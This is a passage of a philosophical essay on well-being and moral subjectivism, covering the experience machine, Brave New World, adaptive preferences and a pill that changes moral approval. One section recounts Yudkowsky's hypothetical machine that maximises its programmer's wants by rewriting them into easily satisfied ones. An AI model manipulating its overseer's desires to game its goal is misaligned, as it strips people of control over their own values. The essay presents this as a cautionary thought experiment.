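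Buscicchi, who is otherwise sympathetic to hedonism, replies that Silverstein has to assume that pleasure is all that ultimately motivates anyone. Most people who consider the machine knowingly choose the option with less pleasure, which is a counterexample to this. To defend the assumption, Silverstein would have to say that they are unconsciously pursuing pleasure, and there is little evidence for that.

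A weaker claim is easier to believe: people may refuse partly because the thought of climbing into a tank is unpleasant, much as they put off going to the dentist. In experiments by Michel Cabanac and colleagues, people tended to answer ethical and even mathematical problems with whichever answers they found more pleasant to consider. Buscicchi accepts that something similar could influence people's reactions to the machine but points out that nobody has shown the effect to be large.

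Even if Silverstein is right about where the desire comes from, it can now be a desire for reality and not for pleasure. A man may start saving money for what it will buy and end up wanting the money itself. The pleasant feeling of being rich, without the money, would then not give him what he wants. Silverstein's account does weaken the inference from people's caring about reality to its being good for them, because the usefulness of truth would explain why they care. But it doesn't threaten a desire theorist, who only needs people to have the desire now and has no reason to distrust it just because they learned it from ordinary experience.

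### Two lives that feel the same

Philosophers who still use the machine against hedonism have changed the comparison. Roger Crisp describes two lives that feel exactly alike. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and loves other people, while in the other he has the same experiences inside a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for him, but most of us think the first is better. Eden Lin defends a similar comparison, partly because it doesn't require anyone to say whether he would plug in.

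Shelly Kagan makes the same point without the technology, using the example of a deceived businessman. The man dies believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they were all deceiving him for personal gain. Nozick observed that we wouldn't want such a life for our children, however happy they were and however well everyone kept the secret.

When Rowland asked people to choose between two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, more than 90% picked the one in touch with reality. But the survey didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) raises a more general objection, which it calls the freebie problem. If two options are identical except that one includes something extra, people have a reason to take the extra even if they doubt that it is worth anything.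 Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that contact with reality is worth 50 points of happiness. Its expected value is half a point, which is enough to decide between two otherwise identical lives but not enough to make you turn down a machine that offered 160 points more.

The objection works well against Rowland's survey, since a convinced but cautious hedonist could have picked reality to be safe. It works less well against people who have thought about Kagan's businessman and concluded that his life went badly for him. They may be hedging without realising it, but few would say that his life was just as good as it seemed and that they called it bad only to be safe.

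Nozick's original offer doesn't have this problem, because people have to give up pleasure to stay in reality. The evidence is therefore mixed. People are biased and often misread the question, but many seem willing to give up some happiness for something real. Hedonists can deny that this makes those people's lives go better, but they haven't shown that the wish is an illusion.

### Gloor's "Reunion"

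Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, imagines that the world's problems are solved and people are queuing for machines that will give each of them the most rewarding experiences possible. You know that two people in the queues were separated eleven years ago in tragic circumstances, after promising to spend the rest of their lives looking for each other. They searched for ten years before each concluded that the other was dead. They are now a few kilometres apart, minutes from entering their machines. If you say nothing, each will soon have a joyful reunion with a virtual version of the other. Gloor asks whether you would tell each of them that the other is alive.

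A hedonist should probably say nothing, because the virtual reunions would come sooner and be at least as happy. But many people would want to run down the queue to tell the couple. Status quo bias is unlikely to explain this, because the couple are about to leave their old lives anyway, and keeping quiet is easiest for a bystander. Fear of machines doesn't explain it very well either, since we can want to tell these two without wanting to stop anyone else in the queue.

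A simpler explanation may be that the couple deserve to know the truth. They are choosing the machines because of a false belief about something that matters enormously to them, so their choices aren't informed. We could think it wrong to keep the truth from them without having a view on which life would be better.

A desire theorist can also explain why silence would be bad for the couple. Each wants to find the other, and meeting a perfect imitation wouldn't satisfy that desire even if it felt the same. This explanation doesn't require real reunions to be better for everyone. If you told the couple and each decided, after thinking it over, that they preferred the virtual reunion, the desire theorist would have no further objection. Gloor concludes only that people who would tell the couple are not making a mistake, not that everyone must tell them. He adds that even someone who would choose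 pleasure for himself might hesitate to choose it for others.

### The user who wants only experiences

Not everyone cares much about contact with reality. In a discussion of his essay, Gloor said that a year earlier he would have entered the machine without hesitation, because specific relationships were then only a very small part of his identity. If he had entered knowing all the facts, would he have made a mistake?

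Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual view that the machine is no problem for desire theorists because most people don't want to use it. Some people do want to use it, and the desire theory seems to imply that they are better off inside. If the rest of us think life in the machine is bad even for them, the desire theory conflicts with our judgement, just as hedonism does.

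A desire theorist could object that the user will forget he plugged in, so he will have ordinary desires about people he takes to be real. He will want his novel to find readers and his daughter to be well, but neither the readers nor the daughter will exist. His life could contain thousands of frustrated desires without his knowing it. Whether this makes the machine bad for him depends on how we weigh those desires against his informed wish to enter, and weighing earlier preferences against later ones is as hard here as it was with the woman's drug.

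But we can imagine a user for whom this reply fails. He cares only about how his life feels, and that won't change in the machine. He enjoys believing that he has a daughter and wouldn't mind learning that he doesn't. He understands exactly what the machine does, he has thought about it calmly, and nobody outside depends on him. Neither a hedonist nor a desire theorist can say that he is making a mistake. To say that he is, we need a value that doesn't depend on his wishes.

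In 1989, Nozick denied that the machine is defective merely because it fails to give us something we want, since that would make getting what we want the standard of a good life. He wrote that connection to actuality "is important whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. Kraut (2024) reads even Nozick's original discussion as claiming both that we would not choose the machine and that we should not. The survey results bear only on the first claim. If the second is true, a user who wants only experiences is no less mistaken when everyone else wants them too.

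Nozick's main example doesn't establish the stronger claim. As Nozick himself says, the person whose friends secretly sneer at his paintings wants their admiration to be real, not merely to take pleasure in it. His life therefore goes badly on the desire theory as well. To support Nozick's claim, the example would have to be about someone who didn't mind whether the admiration was real, and then it is much less obvious that the deception harms him. The fact that students chose reality for Boris doesn't establish the claim either, because they may have assumed that Boris would want reality, as most people do.

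That leaves Nozick's suggestion that we want contact with reality because it is important. If he is right, the user is missing something that most people have noticed. But usefulness could also explain why most people want it. Someone who loses track of reality soon walks into traffic or trusts the wrong people, so we would expect people to care about it even if it had no value of its own. A defender of Nozick can answer that usefulness only explains why we want true beliefs as a means to other things, and that many people still want the truth when it can do them no good, as when they ask how a relative died. That is a fair point, but people come to want many useful things for their own sake, and we don't usually conclude that someone who lacks such a desire is missing something good.

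Philosophers who put knowledge or friendship on an objective list can call the user mistaken without relying on this explanation. But since he already has all the facts and has reasoned well, they can only say that he is wrong about what is valuable, and they still have to explain how they know that.

Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that anyone may stop him from plugging in, or that a company wrongs him by selling him the machine. Mill would have let him make his own mistakes. Nozick allowed that a short stay might be quite acceptable, and objected only to spending the rest of one's life there.

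The user who wants only experiences seems odd partly because hardly anyone brought up in the usual way is like him. If he had become like that by accident, we might put it down to temperament. We would be more suspicious if somebody had raised him from infancy to want nothing else, and more suspicious still if everyone he knew had been raised the same way.

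## Brave New World: people made content from birth

In *Brave New World* (1932), the English novelist Aldous Huxley imagined a government that raises everyone to be content. Its citizens like their work, take a pleasant drug when anything upsets them, and want nothing they can't have.

### How the World State produces contentment

In *Brave New World*, the World State grows its citizens in bottles and sorts them into five castes, from the clever Alphas down to the Epsilons, who do the simplest jobs. The novel opens with a tour of the London hatchery, where technicians slow the pumps that feed the lower-caste embryos. This gives the embryos less oxygen, which stunts the brain first and then the skeleton. Embryos that will work in the tropics pass through hot and cool tunnels. They get painful X-rays in the cool ones, so they leave the bottle with a horror of cold. The Director tells his students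 that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've *got* to do".

The training continues after birth. Nurses let babies of the Delta caste crawl towards books and flowers, then set off alarms and give them electric shocks. According to SparkNotes' *Summary* of the scene, the Director expects 200 repetitions to leave them with an instinctive hatred of both. Older children hear slogans in their sleep, and one expert in the novel calculates that a hundred repetitions three nights a week for four years makes 62,400. Adults have soma, a drug that gives them a holiday from reality without a hangover.

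In *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond, one of the ten Controllers who run the world, explains that people get what they want and never want what they can't get. Epsilons don't sacrifice anything by doing work that Alphas would find unbearable, because they enjoy it. They do seven and a half hours of easy labour, then have soma, games, sex and the "feelies" (films that the audience can feel).

### The Savage and the Controller

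Mond is talking to John, known as the Savage, who grew up on a reservation in New Mexico and takes most of his ideas about life from Shakespeare. John tells Mond that he wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin rather than comfort. Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, along with the right to grow old, catch typhoid and be tortured by pain. John claims them all, and Mond tells him he's welcome to them.

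This is the most famous exchange in the book, but it's only an argument for leaving John alone. The holdouts who refused the wire could have made the same argument. John can't claim the right to be unhappy on behalf of the Epsilons, who aren't claiming it themselves.

An earlier exchange applies to them better. Mond remarks that Edmund, the villain of *King Lear*, would nowadays be sitting in an armchair with his arm round a girl, watching the feelies. John suggests that this Edmund has been punished as heavily as the one who bleeds to death, since his pleasures have degraded him. "Degrade him from what position?" Mond asks. By the standards of his own society, this Edmund is a perfect citizen. John answers with a line from *Troilus and Cressida*, "value dwells not in particular will", meaning that some things are precious in themselves, whether or not anyone prizes them. Mond replies that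 this is going rather far.

Yet Mond agrees with more of this than he lets on. He says that *Othello* is better than the feelies. He was a talented physicist who gave up science to become a Controller rather than be exiled to an island. He values truth and beauty but thinks happiness and stability matter more, so he and John disagree mainly about whether to sacrifice the first pair for the second. He also thinks that society needs Epsilons. When the Controllers settled 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and left them to govern themselves, the Alphas were fighting a civil war within six years, and the 3,000 survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Huxley invented this experiment, so it isn't evidence that a society without Epsilons would fail.

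### Nobody to complain

An Epsilon who operates a lift and likes it has never refused anything, so nobody has overridden his refusal. He has no earlier ambitions for the drug to replace, and no wish to be the sort of person who would want more. His preferences at every point in his life count in favour of the World State.

In the novel, though, the early Controllers machine-gunned 800 people at Golders Green and gassed 2,000 at the British Museum before they settled on slower methods. The Controllers still exile misfits to islands, and one of the main characters, Bernard Marx, is miserable for most of the book. But we can suppose that the massacres are long past and that the conditioning now always works.

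The babies are harder to set aside, because they coo as they crawl towards the flowers and so want something before the alarms start. But parents often frustrate their babies' wishes. If the nurses wrong these babies, it's mainly because of the pain and what the babies will turn into, and a brief wish for a flower doesn't explain why either would be wrong. The lift operator was deprived of oxygen before he could want anything.

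### The baby who doesn't care

We can still make sense of harming someone who has no preferences. In jefftk's example, a mother drinks heavily while pregnant, in a society where people accept that alcohol damages a fetus but keep drinking because "the baby doesn't care". It's true that the baby doesn't care, but that is a terrible reason to keep drinking. In a similar case in Huxley's novel, people spread a rumour that Bernard is short because someone mistook him for a Gamma, one caste above the Deltas, and put alcohol in his bottle. They think of this as an accident that happened to an Alpha, though the hatchery apparently does the same to Gammas on purpose.

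jefftk explained the harm by the child's future suffering. That won't do for the lift operator, who doesn't suffer. To match his case, we have to suppose that the alcohol leaves the child cheerful for life but with the mind of a three-year-old. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed an adult version in 1970, in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent man to the condition of a contented infant. Nagel thought this was a severe misfortune for the man, although the man no longer minds. He did have ambitions before the injury, and a desire theorist can point to those. But it would be strange if someone could avoid harming him just by causing the injury earlier, before he had any.

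The mother's drinking harms her child because the same child would otherwise have been healthy. The example would not apply if the hatchery had instead picked an egg that could only grow into an Epsilon. The lift operator could then not have been anything else, and picking another egg would have produced a different person. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It makes choosing an egg much harder to condemn than starving an embryo.

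Even in the clearer case of the starved embryo, we need a standard by which the lift operator's life is worse than the one he would have had. That standard can't come from his own wishes, since his life satisfies all of them.

### Asking someone who knows both lives

One possible objection to making people content from birth is that they might want a different life if they knew more. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argued that if nearly everyone who has experienced two pleasures prefers one of them, that one is better, even if it comes with more discontent. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and said that a fool who disagrees knows only one side of the question.

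Huxley's characters make poor judges. John and his mother, Linda, have both lived on the reservation and in London. John hates London, while Linda spends the end of her life on soma. Helmholtz Watson, who writes slogans and feelies, chooses exile in the Falkland Islands because he thinks bad weather might help him write something better. Mond sometimes regrets giving up science. None of them has ever been an Epsilon, and nobody could become one and keep the abilities that Mill expected of a judge. Huxley also admitted in a later foreword that he often lets John talk more rationally than his upbringing would warrant.

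In 1986, the American philosopher Peter Railton proposed a more personal judge. On his view, what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want his actual self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and a Lonnie who knew this would want him to want clear fluids. This works well for Lonnie because he and his informed self both want him to feel better.

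It works less well for the lift operator. If his adviser has the operator's own tastes plus the facts, he will probably recommend more soma. If the adviser has the brain the operator would have had with enough oxygen, he may well be horrified by life in the lift. But then his tastes differ from the operator's, and it isn't obvious why they should decide what is good for the operator.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati developed this kind of objection in the 1990s. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel pointed out that some lives include not knowing about the alternatives, as when an Amish man has no idea what else the world offers. An adviser who remembers city life can't have that man's experience. We could wipe the adviser's memory after each life and give him back all the memories at the end, but such a strange experience might affect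 his judgement in unpredictable ways. Rosati added that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it, and that acquiring so much information would change the adviser's character. The person he advises might then reasonably deny that he still speaks for her.

The method therefore assumes that one person can understand both lives, and that their judgment should override that of someone who can't. This is plausible when the lives are similar. Many people have been both depressed and well, so we can ask them about antidepressants, and those whom the drugs have helped are usually glad. But the method is a bad way to judge the lives of people with severe intellectual disabilities. Mill's judges would hardly ever choose to swap places with them, but that choice is better evidence about the judges than about whether those lives go badly.

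### Sour grapes

Another suggestion is that the lift operator's preferences don't count because of how he came to have them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian theorist Jon Elster discussed the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to limited options. Elster thought the fox could be worse off without the grapes even though he no longer wants them.

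The economist Amartya Sen found the same pattern among people in severe poverty. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in poor health. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, so it's very unlikely that they were healthier. Sen thought they had learned not to see their condition as something to complain about. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They felt no anger about it until they learned about alternatives from a government programme, and then they began to demand better.

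These cases are good evidence against taking contentment at face value, but they differ from the lift operator's. The widows presumably still felt ill, so even a hedonist can say something was wrong. The village women changed their minds once they knew more. Elster suggested that we can recognise sour grapes by whether the preference reverses when the rejected option becomes available. The Controllers once tried this by putting the whole of Ireland on a four-hour day, and the workers became restless and took more soma. By Elster's test, their preference for a full day's work wasn't adaptive.

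We would condemn far too many preferences if we dropped the test and called any preference suspect when someone's circumstances or upbringing have fitted it to what he can get. A dancer who loses the use of her legs may take up painting and come to love it more than she loved dancing, and most people gradually stop wanting to be famous. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), the philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that it is often reasonable to adjust our preferences to what is possible, and that we have reason to act on the ones we would endorse on reflection. The dancer would endorse hers, and the lift operator probably would too, if he can reflect on them at all. If he can't, Bruckner's test doesn't apply to him, and the wrong seems to be that somebody took away his ability to reflect.

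Someone who wants to distrust the lift operator's contentment but not the dancer's has to say what he has lost that she hasn't. Serene Khader, who has written a book on adaptive preferences, does this by defining them as preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing. This seems right, but then we have to know what flourishing is before we can tell which preferences to distrust.

### A standard of human flourishing

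Aristotle wrote that nobody would choose to live with a child's mind all his life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. He thought that a human life goes well when a person exercises distinctively human abilities, above all reason. Perfectionists still hold a view of this kind. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka counts physical development, knowledge, and success in carrying out complex plans as goods. An objective list theorist may accept much the same goods without claiming that they have anything to do with human nature.

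By either standard, the hatchery has harmed the lift operator. He would have been better off understanding more of the world and deciding more for himself, even if he would never have wanted to.

Nussbaum offers a standard for governments. She lists ten capabilities, and thinks that a decent society must bring every citizen up to a minimum level of each:

- life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
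- use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, the ability to form a view of what is good and plan one's life
- affiliation with others
- concern for other species and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material environment.

The World State does very well on its citizens' health and play. It fails on their practical reason and their political control, and it takes great care to stop them from loving anyone too much.

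Nussbaum asks only that people be able to do these things. A monk who fasts isn't deprived the way a starving man is, because the monk could eat. This keeps her from condemning everyone who chooses a narrow life. The lift operator hasn't chosen his, since he lacks the abilities he would need to choose another.

Views of this kind apply to him whether or not he would agree, now or in some improved state. But they make a large assumption, that some things are good for people who will never want them. Hurka's appeal to human nature doesn't clearly support this assumption, because jealousy is also part of human nature and nobody suggests that we should cultivate it. Nussbaum relies more on agreement among people from many cultures, but the citizens of the World State would not agree. The last case raises the question of whether a standard of flourishing could give a reason to someone who rejects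 it.

Perfectionists have good reason to welcome antidepressants that help people with serious depression. Someone who gets out of bed, sees her friends and goes back to work is exercising more of her abilities than before. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, accepted that the drugs help such people, but worried that mood drugs could stop people's emotions from fitting the facts of their lives, as Nozick thought they should. The perfectionist objection is stronger against drugs for people who are already well, though even there it depends on what the drug does, since a healthy person who became livelier and more curious would be flourishing more.

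The standard also doesn't imply that contentment in a hard life is false. A farmer who never learned to read may have real happiness that is worth having. The perfectionist says only that learning to read would have been good for him, which is a reason to build a school but not to make him discontented. Most people would accept this. Disabilities that no school or treatment can remove are harder cases. A perfectionist has to say that a life with such a disability lacks something good, though he needn't say that it is a bad life or worth any less to the person living it.

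### Pearce's defence of engineered happiness

These complaints about the World State all concern what it takes away from people. The British philosopher David Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, argues that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering and replace it with lifelong well-being. His ethical argument rests on negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most. He thinks Huxley unfairly gave this project a bad name.

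Pearce replied to the novel in "Brave New World?", a 2000 essay that also appears in his collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017). In the section *Totalitarian*, Pearce argues that the novel frightens us because the state controls its citizens' heredity and upbringing, and we fear being controlled. Huxley later said that the most serious defect of his story was that it gave the Savage only two options, London or the reservation, leaving out any happy society that doesn't make its people stupid.

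Pearce wants people to be happier without losing their intelligence or their ability to respond to events. *Wirehead Hedonism*, a web essay supporting this programme, describes "gradients" of well-being. Moods would still rise and fall, but within a much higher range, so a bad day would feel better than a good one does now. The essay argues that this needn't make anyone passive, because even crude drugs that act on dopamine tend to make animals explore more and find more things rewarding. On his site HedWeb, Pearce cites the theory that low mood evolved partly as a form of submission, which helps keep hierarchies stable, and concludes that happier people would be harder to exploit.

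The evidence for this last claim is thin. Dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking, as the essay on wireheading acknowledges, and an energetic worker who is never depressed might suit an exploitative employer well. Charles McCormick, in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, also objects that only people who can afford such technologies get to use them. If this created a hereditary class of cheerful, clever people, they would be rather like Huxley's Alphas.

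Social control is also harder to avoid than Pearce suggests. *Wirehead Hedonism* predicts that once people stop ageing, society will have to regulate who may have children and will select genes for traits such as kindness. The essay asks who will make these decisions but doesn't answer.

But Pearce is right about the main point. If children were born with a sunnier temperament and could think, love and argue as well as anyone, they would do well by Nussbaum's list and probably better than we do. They wouldn't have consented to their temperament, but we didn't consent to ours either, and natural selection didn't shape it for our enjoyment. Someone who insists on keeping the old range of moods is also choosing for the next generation. In the *Things Go Wrong* section of his essay, Pearce argues that calling scientifically engineered bliss wrong in itself "rests on obscure metaphysics". We can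 object to starving embryos of oxygen without any metaphysics, but we seem to need some further argument to object to happiness that doesn't deprive people of anything else.

This is a problem for the neighbour, because the man with the coffee doesn't lose any of his abilities either. But she can still object that the doctor never asked him.

### Lewis on shaping people without a standard

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the Christian writer C. S. Lewis objected to the people doing the shaping. He believed that all the great traditions had recognised an objective moral law, which he called the Tao. A Roman father who teaches his son that it is good to die for his country may believe this himself and think that he too must live by it. Lewis compared him to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. If the father thinks there is no truth in the matter but finds it useful for his son to believe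 it, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who treats young birds however suits his own purposes.

Lewis then imagined a generation with the power to decide what all its descendants will value. He called the few people in charge the "conditioners". They can't appeal to duty, because they have to decide whether people should go on having a sense of duty. Only their own impulses are left to guide them, and Lewis expected the desire for pleasure to win. Mond says that "duty's duty" and that a Controller can't consult his own preference. Lewis would have answered that Mond has no grounds for obeying his own sense of duty, since he manufactures other people's.

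The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discusses Lewis in a series of essays about AI, replies that if the absence of an objective moral law would make us all tyrants, that is a reason to hope there is one, but not evidence that there is. He adds that Lewis's argument would also make ordinary parents tyrants if there were no such law. A young child has few settled values for a parent to consult, so anyone who teaches her to share is partly making her who she is.

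Carlsmith also distinguishes creating someone from altering someone. Suppose you can bring about either Alice, who would care only about making paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy and beauty. If you choose Bob, you haven't enslaved him. He is glad to exist, he acts on his own values, and he is as free as anyone else, since everyone's character has causes. If Alice already existed, breaking into her house and rewriting her brain would be quite different.

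This distinction supports Pearce's position more than Mond's. Parents who choose a cheerful embryo are choosing who will exist, whereas the hatchery damages an embryo that already exists. But Carlsmith doesn't think creating people is always innocent. He says it still looks like tyranny if a dictator fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. He also suggests we may owe certain resources and rights to the people we create, even if they are happy to exist without them. If so, the World State could wrong an Epsilon it had designed from the egg.

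Carlsmith's most important reply is that people who don't believe in the Tao can still have good reasons. Lewis assumed that without it the conditioners would have only whim to go on. But someone who loves beauty and freedom can refuse to make her descendants indifferent to them because she doesn't want a world without beauty and freedom. Lewis would say that she can't rely on her love of freedom when its value is what's in question. Carlsmith accepts that she has to rely on it, and sees no confusion in that, because she has only her own values to judge by.

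This seems a good answer to the charge that such a preference is only a whim. A preference that someone has thought about carefully, and that fits with everything else she cares about, isn't arbitrary in the way a craving is. But it is still her preference, and it protects her descendants only while she or someone like her is in charge. Mond can at least see that *Othello* is better than the feelies. If he trains a successor who can't, nobody in the government will think the lift operator has missed anything.

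## A pill that makes everyone approve

Mond could at least see what the lift operator had missed. Now suppose nobody sees anything wrong with secretly drugging people into contentment. A company sells a pill that makes whoever takes it approve of the practice, without affecting their mood, memory or intelligence. Everyone takes it, including the neighbour. The next time she hears about the doctor and the coffee, she thinks he did a good thing.

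The pill changes what people approve of but not what they want for themselves. A driver can approve of parking fines and still hate getting one. Similarly, many people in this world would rather nobody drugged their own coffee, so the doctor still drugs people against their wishes. But nobody disapproves of what he does any more, and the question is whether it is still wrong.

### The argument against simple subjectivism

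On one simple version of subjectivism, "wrong" means "disapproved of by us". The pill provides a short argument against it:

1. If "wrong" means "disapproved of by us", then drugging people stops being wrong once everyone has taken the pill.
2. It doesn't stop being wrong.
3. So "wrong" doesn't mean "disapproved of by us".

A subjectivist of this kind can hardly reject the first step, because by his definition an act that nobody disapproves of isn't wrong. He could reject the second and insist that the pill makes the doctor's act permissible, but that is hard to believe if the doctor takes the pill on purpose. Suppose the doctor feels guilty about his plan, and "wrong" just means "disapproved of by me". He could then avoid doing wrong either by leaving the man alone or by taking the pill and going ahead, and the definition gives him no reason to prefer the first. The reference site Arbital's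 *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a harsher example, a pill that would make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. It would be a mistake to conclude that you should take this pill because the murders would then be all right.

The argument refutes only a definition of wrongness. Wrongness might still depend on our attitudes in some more complicated way, or there might be no such thing.

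### Enoch's "what if" test

The philosopher David Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, uses a more general version of the argument as a test. He takes a claim and asks whether it would still have been true if our beliefs and practices had been very different. Top hats are out of fashion, but they wouldn't be if we all wore them and thought they were cool. Smoking would still cause cancer if we all thought it harmless. Enoch then applies the test to gender discrimination. It seems clear to him that it would still be wrong in a society where everyone accepted it, and that this is why we would want such a society to change.

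He has another test, based on a joke he borrows from Korsgaard. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. This is funny because the only thing wrong with spinach is that the child doesn't like it. But it isn't funny when a woman is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages because she would have believed that the sun goes round the earth, or when a man is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century because he would have accepted slavery.

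The neighbour can apply this test to the pill. "I'm glad I never took it, because I'd have approved of drugging people, and that's wrong" sounds sensible, but it would be silly to say the same about a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake.

In Enoch's view, his tests show that moral claims are meant to be objective, but whether there are any objective moral truths is a further question. A Catholic may well think that the doctrines of the Church would still be true if everyone stopped believing them, but that doesn't make them true. Similarly, an error theorist could agree with Enoch about every example and still think that nothing is morally wrong.

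Enoch also points out that many philosophers try to pass his tests without believing in moral facts that are independent of us. One way is to choose more carefully whose attitudes count.

### The machine told "do what I want"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, came to the problem by thinking about machines. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had asked him whether, on his view, "I should do X" meant that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky answered in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) that it didn't, and explained why.

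Suppose you build a very powerful machine and try to give it the goal "do what I want". You get close, and the machine scores outcomes by how much there is of whatever its programmer wants and how strongly he wants it:

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | 60 |

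At first the programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to get. The machine can score 20 by producing X, or 60 by altering the programmer so that he strongly wants Y and then producing Y, which might be something as stable and easy to make as iron atoms. Yudkowsky thought that such a machine would destroy the world. The officials replaced the desires of the woman who was grateful afterwards with ones they could easily satisfy, and the machine would be doing the same on a larger scale.

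Yudkowsky considered some repairs and thought none of them worked. The designers could limit how much the strength of a desire counts, but the machine would still prefer desires it had a better chance of satisfying. Suppose they cap the score at 20. A 90% chance of getting enough X is worth 18 on average, but making the programmer want iron is worth 19.8 if the machine has a 99% chance of getting enough iron. They could forbid the machine to change the programmer, but then it couldn't talk to him, since talking to people changes them. If they forbade only particular ways of changing him, it would look for others.

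We don't judge the future as this machine does. Yudkowsky wrote that if we did, we would cheerfully ask somebody to make us want something easy to get. One reader of the essay objected that people do exactly this when they take up ascetic philosophies, and that few would turn down a pill that made them like vegetable juice. Another replied that these people change only the wants that serve as a means to something else. The juice drinker still wants to be healthy and enjoy his drinks, and the pill helps him do both. This seems right about the juice drinker, though perhaps not about every ascetic.

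Another reader thought there was an obvious fix. The designers could define the programmer's wants as what he wanted before they switched the machine on, so the machine would gain nothing by altering him afterwards. Yudkowsky's account of morality relies on a similar idea.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When you press 2, + and 3, an ordinary one works out what 2 + 3 is, while the other works out what it will display. If somebody tampers with the wiring so that both display 6, the ordinary calculator is wrong but the other is right, because whatever it displays is the correct answer to its question.

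The simple subjectivist treats us like the second calculator. Whatever we end up approving of is right, however we came to approve of it, so the pill can't lead us into a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks we are like the first calculator. When we ask what we should do, we mean something like "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" The full question has perhaps a thousand parts, and nobody can write them all down. One part he mentions is how we can get more control over our own lives, which is a promising start for a case against the doctor. On this view, the pill makes us ask a different question while the answer to our original question stays the same.

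Arbital describes a developed version of this view called extrapolated volition. Suppose a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think he would have asked for it if he had known. You have extrapolated what he wants by imagining him better informed. You could also imagine him with more time to weigh arguments, or with more self-knowledge and self-control. On this view, "right", as a person uses the word, refers to whatever this process would lead to if it started from the mind he has at that moment. The idea is close to Railton's informed adviser, but it explains what is right, not just what is good for one person.

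This allows people to be wrong about morality and to learn more about it. But it doesn't let the pill change what is right, because the process has to start from the minds they have now. If you imagine yourself after taking a pill that makes you want to kill people, you should conclude that your new self would want something other than what is right, rather than work out what would be right for that self.

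Arbital compares this with counting apples. If there are six apples on a table, a pill that makes you think there are seven doesn't add one. If somebody changed what people do when they count, those people would be answering a different question, and there would still be six apples. The comparison helps show how an answer can be independent of the person working it out, even though his mind determines which question he is asking. But a man who has taken the counting pill can discover his mistake by pairing the apples with his fingers, while people who have taken the approval pill may have no comparable way to discover theirs.

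### Fixing a word by how we actually are

This view uses a device familiar from the philosophy of colour. We might say that something is red if it tends to look red to normal human beings. Now suppose everyone loses their colour vision and sees only shades of grey. Most people think ripe tomatoes would still be red. We can accommodate this by saying that something is red if it tends to look red to normal human beings *as they actually are*. Philosophers call this rigidifying the definition. Tomatoes stay red in the grey world because the standard is how they look to people with our actual colour vision.

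Some words work differently. In *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, López de Sa (2006) discusses *The Simpsons*, which he thinks is very funny. If our sense of humour changed so completely that the show amused nobody, he thinks most of us wouldn't want to say that it was still funny and that those unlucky people were failing to see the joke. "Funny", "tasty", "sexy" and "cool" all seem to depend on how people respond in the situation we are imagining.

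A subjectivist can use the device to escape the argument from the pill by saying that an act is wrong if we, as we actually are, disapprove of it. We actually disapprove of what the doctor did, so it would still have been wrong if everyone had taken the pill. This view passes Enoch's "what if" test, although it still explains wrongness entirely by our attitudes.

We can see what he has done by separating the attitudes people use to judge from the world they are judging:

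| | Drugging in a world without the pill | Drugging in a world with the pill |
|---|---|---|
| By our attitudes | Wrong | Wrong |
| By the attitudes the pill produces | Not wrong | Not wrong |

The simple subjectivist judges each world by the attitudes of the people in it, so his verdict changes from "wrong" to "not wrong" when everyone takes the pill. The device keeps us in the top row whichever world we consider, which raises the question of why that row should be the one that counts.

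### What people who have taken the pill can say

If the pill changed only one opinion, people who took it would still care about running their own lives. With enough time to think, they might notice that their new opinion conflicted with this and give it up. Suppose, then, that the pill also changes whatever would lead them back to their old opinion, so that they go on approving of the doctor however much they learn and reflect.

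These people can use the device too. When they say "as we actually are," they refer to themselves, just as "here" refers to wherever the speaker is. They can say that drugging people is fine, that it would still be fine if everyone disapproved of it, and that people before the pill were wrong to disapprove. Their verdict passes the "what if" test as easily as ours. The device makes anyone's verdict independent of attitudes they only imagine having, whatever their actual attitudes are, so it gives our verdict no more warrant than theirs.

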